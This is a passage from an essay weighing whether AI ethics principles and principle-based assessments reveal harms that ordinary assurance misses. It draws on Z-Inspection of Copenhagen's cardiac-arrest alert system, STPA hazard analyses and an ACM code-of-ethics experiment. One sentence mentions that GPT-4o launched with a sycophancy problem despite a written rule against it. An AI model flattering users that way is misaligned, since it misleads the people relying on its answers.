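This reply works for the committee but leaves the decision with the developer, who has reasons to choose the measure that makes its system look best. Amsterdam could have satisfied such a standard with any of the four measures that Lighthouse Reports calculated. Courts can correct a bad choice, but only if somebody suspects discrimination and can afford to sue. A company that has followed a listed standard is unlikely to investigate much further.

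### What two inspectors would agree on

A rule is checkable if two competent inspectors who examine the same system separately would reach the same verdict. They would nearly always agree on whether a credit model keeps logs, whether an operator can stop a robot, and whether a telephone assistant announces that it is software. Principles lose little of their meaning when regulators can turn them into requirements for a record, a control or a notice.

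Inspectors can also agree about accuracy and robustness once the team has stated the operating conditions and a limit. EASA's learning assurance is the strictest about this, because it requires developers to define the conditions before training. The resulting measurements are meaningful only within those conditions.

Principles about bias, attachment and fundamental rights mostly become a duty to carry out an assessment. The two inspectors would agree that a report exists and covers the required headings, but they might disagree about its conclusion that pilots won't grow attached to the cockpit assistant. Such duties can still change what developers do by making someone think about attachment, but developers can also write the report without giving it any thought.

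Engineers may leave these assessments until last. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes an assurance case for an AI-based simulation of UK airspace. Its developers relied heavily on EASA's sections on AI assurance and left the guidance on other subjects, from security to ethics, for an extended version of the case. This order was reasonable because the case was a work in progress and accuracy was the hard, novel part. But a team that works in this order and runs out of time will have finished only the part that most resembles conventional assurance.

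The guidelines' aims for democracy, future generations and public participation have almost no binding equivalent in the high-risk duties. An inspector examines one product at a time, and a single CV-sorting tool rarely has a measurable effect on democracy, even if thousands of them together might. Legislators chose to make participation voluntary, although an inspector could check it by reading the minutes of a meeting with benefit recipients and seeing what the developers changed afterwards.

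## Do principle-based assessments find what ordinary assurance misses?

A duty to assess fundamental rights or attachment is worth the effort only if assessors find problems they would otherwise have missed, or if somebody acts differently as a result. Some researchers have applied the EU guidelines to working systems to see what problems this reveals. Others have used safety engineers' own methods to look for the same kinds of harm.

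### An inspection of Copenhagen's emergency line

When someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation. Dispatchers on Copenhagen's emergency line were failing to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests during the call, so they could not tell those callers to start chest compressions. The city's emergency service therefore commissioned a machine learning system that analyses every call and alerts the dispatcher when a cardiac arrest seems likely. It went into use in autumn 2020.

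Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) examined this system in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, using Z-Inspection, a procedure they had built around the EU guidelines. About 30 people took part, including doctors, lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists. They first described who was involved in a call and what each person needed from it. They then wrote down, in their own words, every problem they noticed. Four separate groups matched the problems to the EU's principles and requirements, and a workshop merged the results into a list of ten.

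The inspectors could draw on two earlier studies. In the first, researchers at the city's emergency service ran the system on recordings of 108,607 calls, including 918 about cardiac arrests. It recognised a cardiac arrest after a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers, but only 21% of its alerts were correct, compared with 33% of theirs. The second, by Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), was a randomised trial with 5,242 calls, published six months before the inspectors' paper. The system recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did alone, but showing dispatchers its alerts did not significantly improve their recognition.

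The table lists the ten problems. "Yes" means a competent team would normally find the problem through a clinical trial, usability or security testing, or the usual checks on medical software.

| Problem | Would ordinary validation find it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear whether dispatchers must follow an alert | Yes | Usability testers need to know the operator's role |
| Unclear who can see callers' personal data | Partly | Security tests cover access, but the law decides how long to keep data |
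| Only dispatchers consented to the trial | No | Research ethics boards normally deal with this |
| Training data may lack some accents and languages | Yes | Testers can compare errors by language |
| False alarms may take ambulances from other patients | Yes | The trial counted false alarms |
| Nobody can explain an alert | Partly | Tests can show whether this hinders dispatchers, but not who is owed an explanation |
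| Attackers might manipulate the system | Yes | Security testers look for this |
| The system has no proven benefit | Yes | The trial measured its effect on recognition |
| The trials lacked a diverse group of people | Yes | Reviewers of clinical trials check who took part |
| Unclear whether the system is a medical device | Yes | Makers of medical software normally settle this first |

Validation would have found seven of the ten, and the trial had already supplied the evidence for two of those. Validation would clearly have missed only one, the issue of consent. That issue did not originate in AI ethics, since medical researchers have argued about consent for decades. In this case, the regional research ethics committee had waived the need for its approval.

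Some of the marks credit validation with checks that a clinical team could have run but might not have thought of, such as comparing errors by language. The inspectors heard at a workshop that the system missed more cardiac arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect, but they did not measure the difference themselves. They reanalysed anonymised trial data and confirmed the trial's main findings, but they had no access to the model and, to prevent conflicts of interest, avoided contact with the company that built it.

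The inspection also raised two matters that no trial would settle. The first is that callers do not know that software is listening to them. The second is how much weight to give a dispatcher's freedom to disagree with the system. If the system recognises more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do, requiring dispatchers to obey every alert might help more people survive, though about four in five alerts would be false.

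It is hard to say how much the principles contributed to this. The experts knew the EU guidelines from the start, but they described the problems before matching them to the guidelines' requirements. Zicari and colleagues report that they had no difficulty finding issues and that "the challenge was to stop responding," which the guidelines helped them do. Thirty people from the same professions might have produced much the same list without the guidelines.

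The list also contains more questions than findings. In four of the ten descriptions, Zicari and colleagues say that something is unclear, and they left checking the claims for a later paper. They also write in one place that dispatchers helped to design the alert and in another that dispatchers had no part in the system's design, a contradiction that would have led someone reviewing an assurance case to ask for the records.

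The inspectors' recommendations included explaining alerts to dispatchers, using more representative training data, and consulting callers and patients. But the system was already in use, and they acknowledge that they cannot make an organisation follow their advice. Assessors who start earlier have a better chance of changing the system. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a team that used Z-Inspection to question its early design decisions for a tool that predicts diabetes from genetic data. According to *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025), research with the method has shown that systematic assessments improve system design. That may well be true, but we would also need to know how much ordinary validation would have improved the same designs.

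### Ethical claims in assurance cases

Another approach keeps the engineers' form of argument and puts the principles at the top. Researchers at the University of York proposed a template for this in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). The top claim is that using a particular system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. The argument below it rests on justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respect for human autonomy, with transparency supporting them. For a driverless taxi service, the part on justice might have to show that the people who risk being hit also get some of the benefit.

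The template makes awkward questions harder to skip, because a reviewer can see when a branch of the argument has no evidence. But the York researchers tried it on a hypothetical taxi service, so they had no real system to find faults in.

In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) adapt STPA, a hazard analysis method that starts from losses, to ethical requirements. In their worked example, the AI system gives a wrong explanation of its output. They list possible causes, such as an unsuitable explanation method or unsuitable data, and derive four requirements. One is that the system should display explanations beside its decisions, which a tester can verify by demonstration.

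The analysis is partly circular. One of Zhou and Chen's eight losses for transparency is the "loss of documentation" about the data, which is not in itself a harm to anyone. The matching hazard is that nobody obtained the documentation, and the resulting constraint is that somebody should document the data. An analyst who treats missing documentation as the loss will end up asking for documentation without discovering whom its absence hurts.

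Zhou and Chen applied their platform to software that shortlists job applicants. The supplier answers a series of questions, and an ethics validator marks each answer green or red until all are satisfactory. Zhou and Chen report no measurements and no problem that this process found in the software. They define users as the people who rely on the system to make decisions, which here means recruiters. Rejected applicants fit only under "general public", which they leave out of their model of who depends on whom. The bank's contract similarly left out its 415 good applicants.

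Both projects support the engineers' view that an assurance case can include ethical claims as easily as technical ones, but they don't show whether including ethical claims reveals anything that ordinary assurance misses.

### Hazard analysis without a list of principles

In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) used STPA without any list of AI principles. After naming the losses, they drew a diagram of who controls whom. For each instruction in the diagram, they asked what would happen if someone failed to give it, gave it when they should not, gave it at the wrong time, or gave too much or too little of it. They then worked out how each mistake could happen.

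The analysts first assessed the software that doctors and pharmacists in most US states use to score how likely a patient is to misuse prescription drugs. States adopted these scores to prevent deaths from opioid overdoses, but the software is designed to reduce "diversion", the illegal supply or misuse of prescribed drugs. The analysts saw that these aims could conflict, because a patient who is refused a prescription may turn to a more dangerous source. Nationally, diversion fell and overdose deaths rose after the programmes began, although this does not show that the scores caused the deaths. The analysts also found that doctors had a reason to turn away patients with high scores, because the programme rated the doctors too.

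The scores themselves are often wrong. Jatho and colleagues cite research on a similar model in which only 11% of the patients with the top 1% of scores needed help, and that group included 37% of all the patients who needed it. If such a model flagged the top 1% of 100,000 patients, it would flag 890 people wrongly and miss about 190 of the 300 who needed help.

For face recognition in criminal justice, the team identified 21 hazardous states and 32 unsafe actions. In one scenario, the software matches the suspect to a lookalike, a witness mistakenly confirms the match, and a judge issues an arrest warrant. This can happen without any component failing. Even software that was right 99.9% of the time would misidentify 5,400 people if police used it once on each of New York City's 5.4 million adults.

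This is good evidence that an established method can handle social harms, but weaker evidence that engineers would look for such harms unprompted. Jatho and colleagues wanted to test whether STPA could reveal social and ethical risks, so they included those among the losses at the start. Their diagram of the development process includes the action "define social and ethical success metrics". The first team also included a sociologist, whose contribution Jatho and colleagues say helped both analyses.

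Jatho and colleagues write that others had already noticed the mismatch between the prescription score and its purpose, and that the failures of face recognition were well known. Bloomfield and Rushby are therefore too generous when they describe the hazards in both systems as previously unrecognised. Jatho and colleagues claim only that the mismatch emerged in the first steps of STPA, whereas earlier researchers had needed a lot of work to find it. But analysts who have read the earlier research could be expected to find it faster. Jatho's team also had no access to the prescription system or to the police version of the face recognition system, and worked mostly from manuals, patents and other public documents.

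Other researchers have reached similar results on a small scale. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon applied STPA and an older method, which lists the ways each step could fail, to text-to-image software. They found social and ethical risks, which neither method was designed to find, but the paper covers only part of a full analysis. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) uses three further case studies to develop a guide to using STPA on AI.

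It is less certain that companies would use such methods. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani, Edgar and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners and concluded that safety methods would give practitioners' work on social risks a useful structure. But the practitioners were giving their first reactions to methods the interviewers had just introduced. STPA is also hard for outsiders to take part in. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers who used it to study public-sector algorithms found it so complex that they asked participants to concentrate on mapping who controlled what. People with no engineering training could probably contribute more to the previous step, deciding what counts as a loss.

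### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

An assessment takes weeks, but most developers will only ever read a set of principles. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, changes developers' decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company and to decide what they would do in 11 situations, most of them based on dilemmas that programmers had described online. A randomly chosen group saw the code of ethics, and the rest were told only that the company had "strong ethical standards".

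The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. In one situation, which resembled the Volkswagen scandal, the developer had to decide whether to write software that would evade a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write it, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

That is 43% against 38%, but the groups were small, so the true effect on this decision could be anything from a fall of 13 percentage points in the share willing to cheat to a rise of 24 points. The experiment therefore rules out a dramatic effect but not a modest one. It also compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics, so it doesn't show how either compares with giving no ethical guidance.

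Evidence from outside software is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several further studies to support the claim that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions.

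McNamara and colleagues did find one difference. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may be more scrupulous anyway. Still, a story about people who got caught may influence a programmer more than a principle does. The childcare benefits scandal may have influenced the officials behind Amsterdam's Smart Check in the same way.

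We can learn little from the experiment about principles that come with procedures. An ACM member can read the code of ethics and forget it, but a team that must complete a bias assessment before release has to produce one. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o fits this explanation, since the company had a written rule against sycophancy but no test for it that could have stopped the launch.

### Sorting failures by cause

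Incident records offer another kind of evidence. An analyst could sort a large collection of AI failures into those that testing against the specification would have prevented, those that validation with real users would have prevented, and those that could have been prevented only after someone recognised the harm as a harm. The share in the last group would roughly measure what principles could add.

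Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures, in which one part does not do what it should, from system failures, in which the parts work as specified but interact in a way that nobody anticipated. They attribute many of the worst recent disasters, including nuclear accidents and the banking collapse of 2008, to system failures. They also think current AI is unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failures, the kind that testing is best at finding. They base these judgements on examples, not counts.

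Any count would depend heavily on how the analyst classified the hard cases. Bloomfield and Rushby list Horizon as a system failure, presumably because the injustice required prosecutors and courts as well as software. But Horizon also had bugs that ordinary testing should have caught, so an analyst could reasonably put it in either group, or in both.

Incident records also leave out successes. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after a limited pilot, so a collection of harmful deployments might not include it, even though it is one of the clearest cases of a fairness requirement affecting a decision. Harms that victims cannot detect, such as a biased rejection, are probably missing too.

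### A fair comparison

A controlled comparison of the two kinds of assessment on the same system would settle most of this. None of the studies described here is one. Z-Inspection had no comparison group, Jatho and colleagues chose social losses in advance, and McNamara and colleagues tested individual readers. Software engineers have run experiments of the right general kind, though. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compares methods of safety analysis, and researchers could adapt that approach as follows:

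1. Choose several systems, such as a credit model, a welfare model and a medical tool. Include some whose harms are already known to the researchers but not to the participants.
2. Form teams with the same mix of engineers, lawyers and specialists in the field, and assign them to groups at random.
3. Give every team the same documents, the same access to the system and the same training in hazard analysis. Give half the teams the EU's assessment list as well, and give the other half equal time to continue their own analysis.
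4. Rewrite all the reported problems in neutral language, so that judges cannot tell which teams had the list.
5. Have the judges decide which problems are real and how serious they are, and count false alarms as well as discoveries.
6. Ask each team whether it would release the system, change it or abandon it.

The third step matters because Z-Inspection combined a list of principles with an unusually varied group of experts. If teams with the same mix of experts do equally well without the list, organisations should spend their money on the experts. The last step would show whether extra findings lead to different decisions.

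Such an experiment would be expensive. Suppose 40% of ordinary teams notice that a credit model rejects good applicants from one part of town, and the list raises this to 70%. Researchers would need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With five people per team, that is 400 professionals. Researchers could use fewer if they measured how many of several known problems each team found.

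The choice of known problems could also decide the result. The list will look useless if most of the problems are software bugs and indispensable if most concern consent or redress. Researchers could reduce this bias by asking people affected by similar systems, including rejected applicants, which problems matter to them.

The hardest part of comparing teams with and without a list of principles may be finding engineers who don't already know the principles. Jatho and colleagues used no list, but they had read NIST's framework and knew about the EU's plans for an AI Act. Many engineers have now come across fairness and human oversight in their training or in company policy. If teams without the list found discrimination just as often, the list might be unnecessary, or those teams might already have learned from the principles to look for discrimination.
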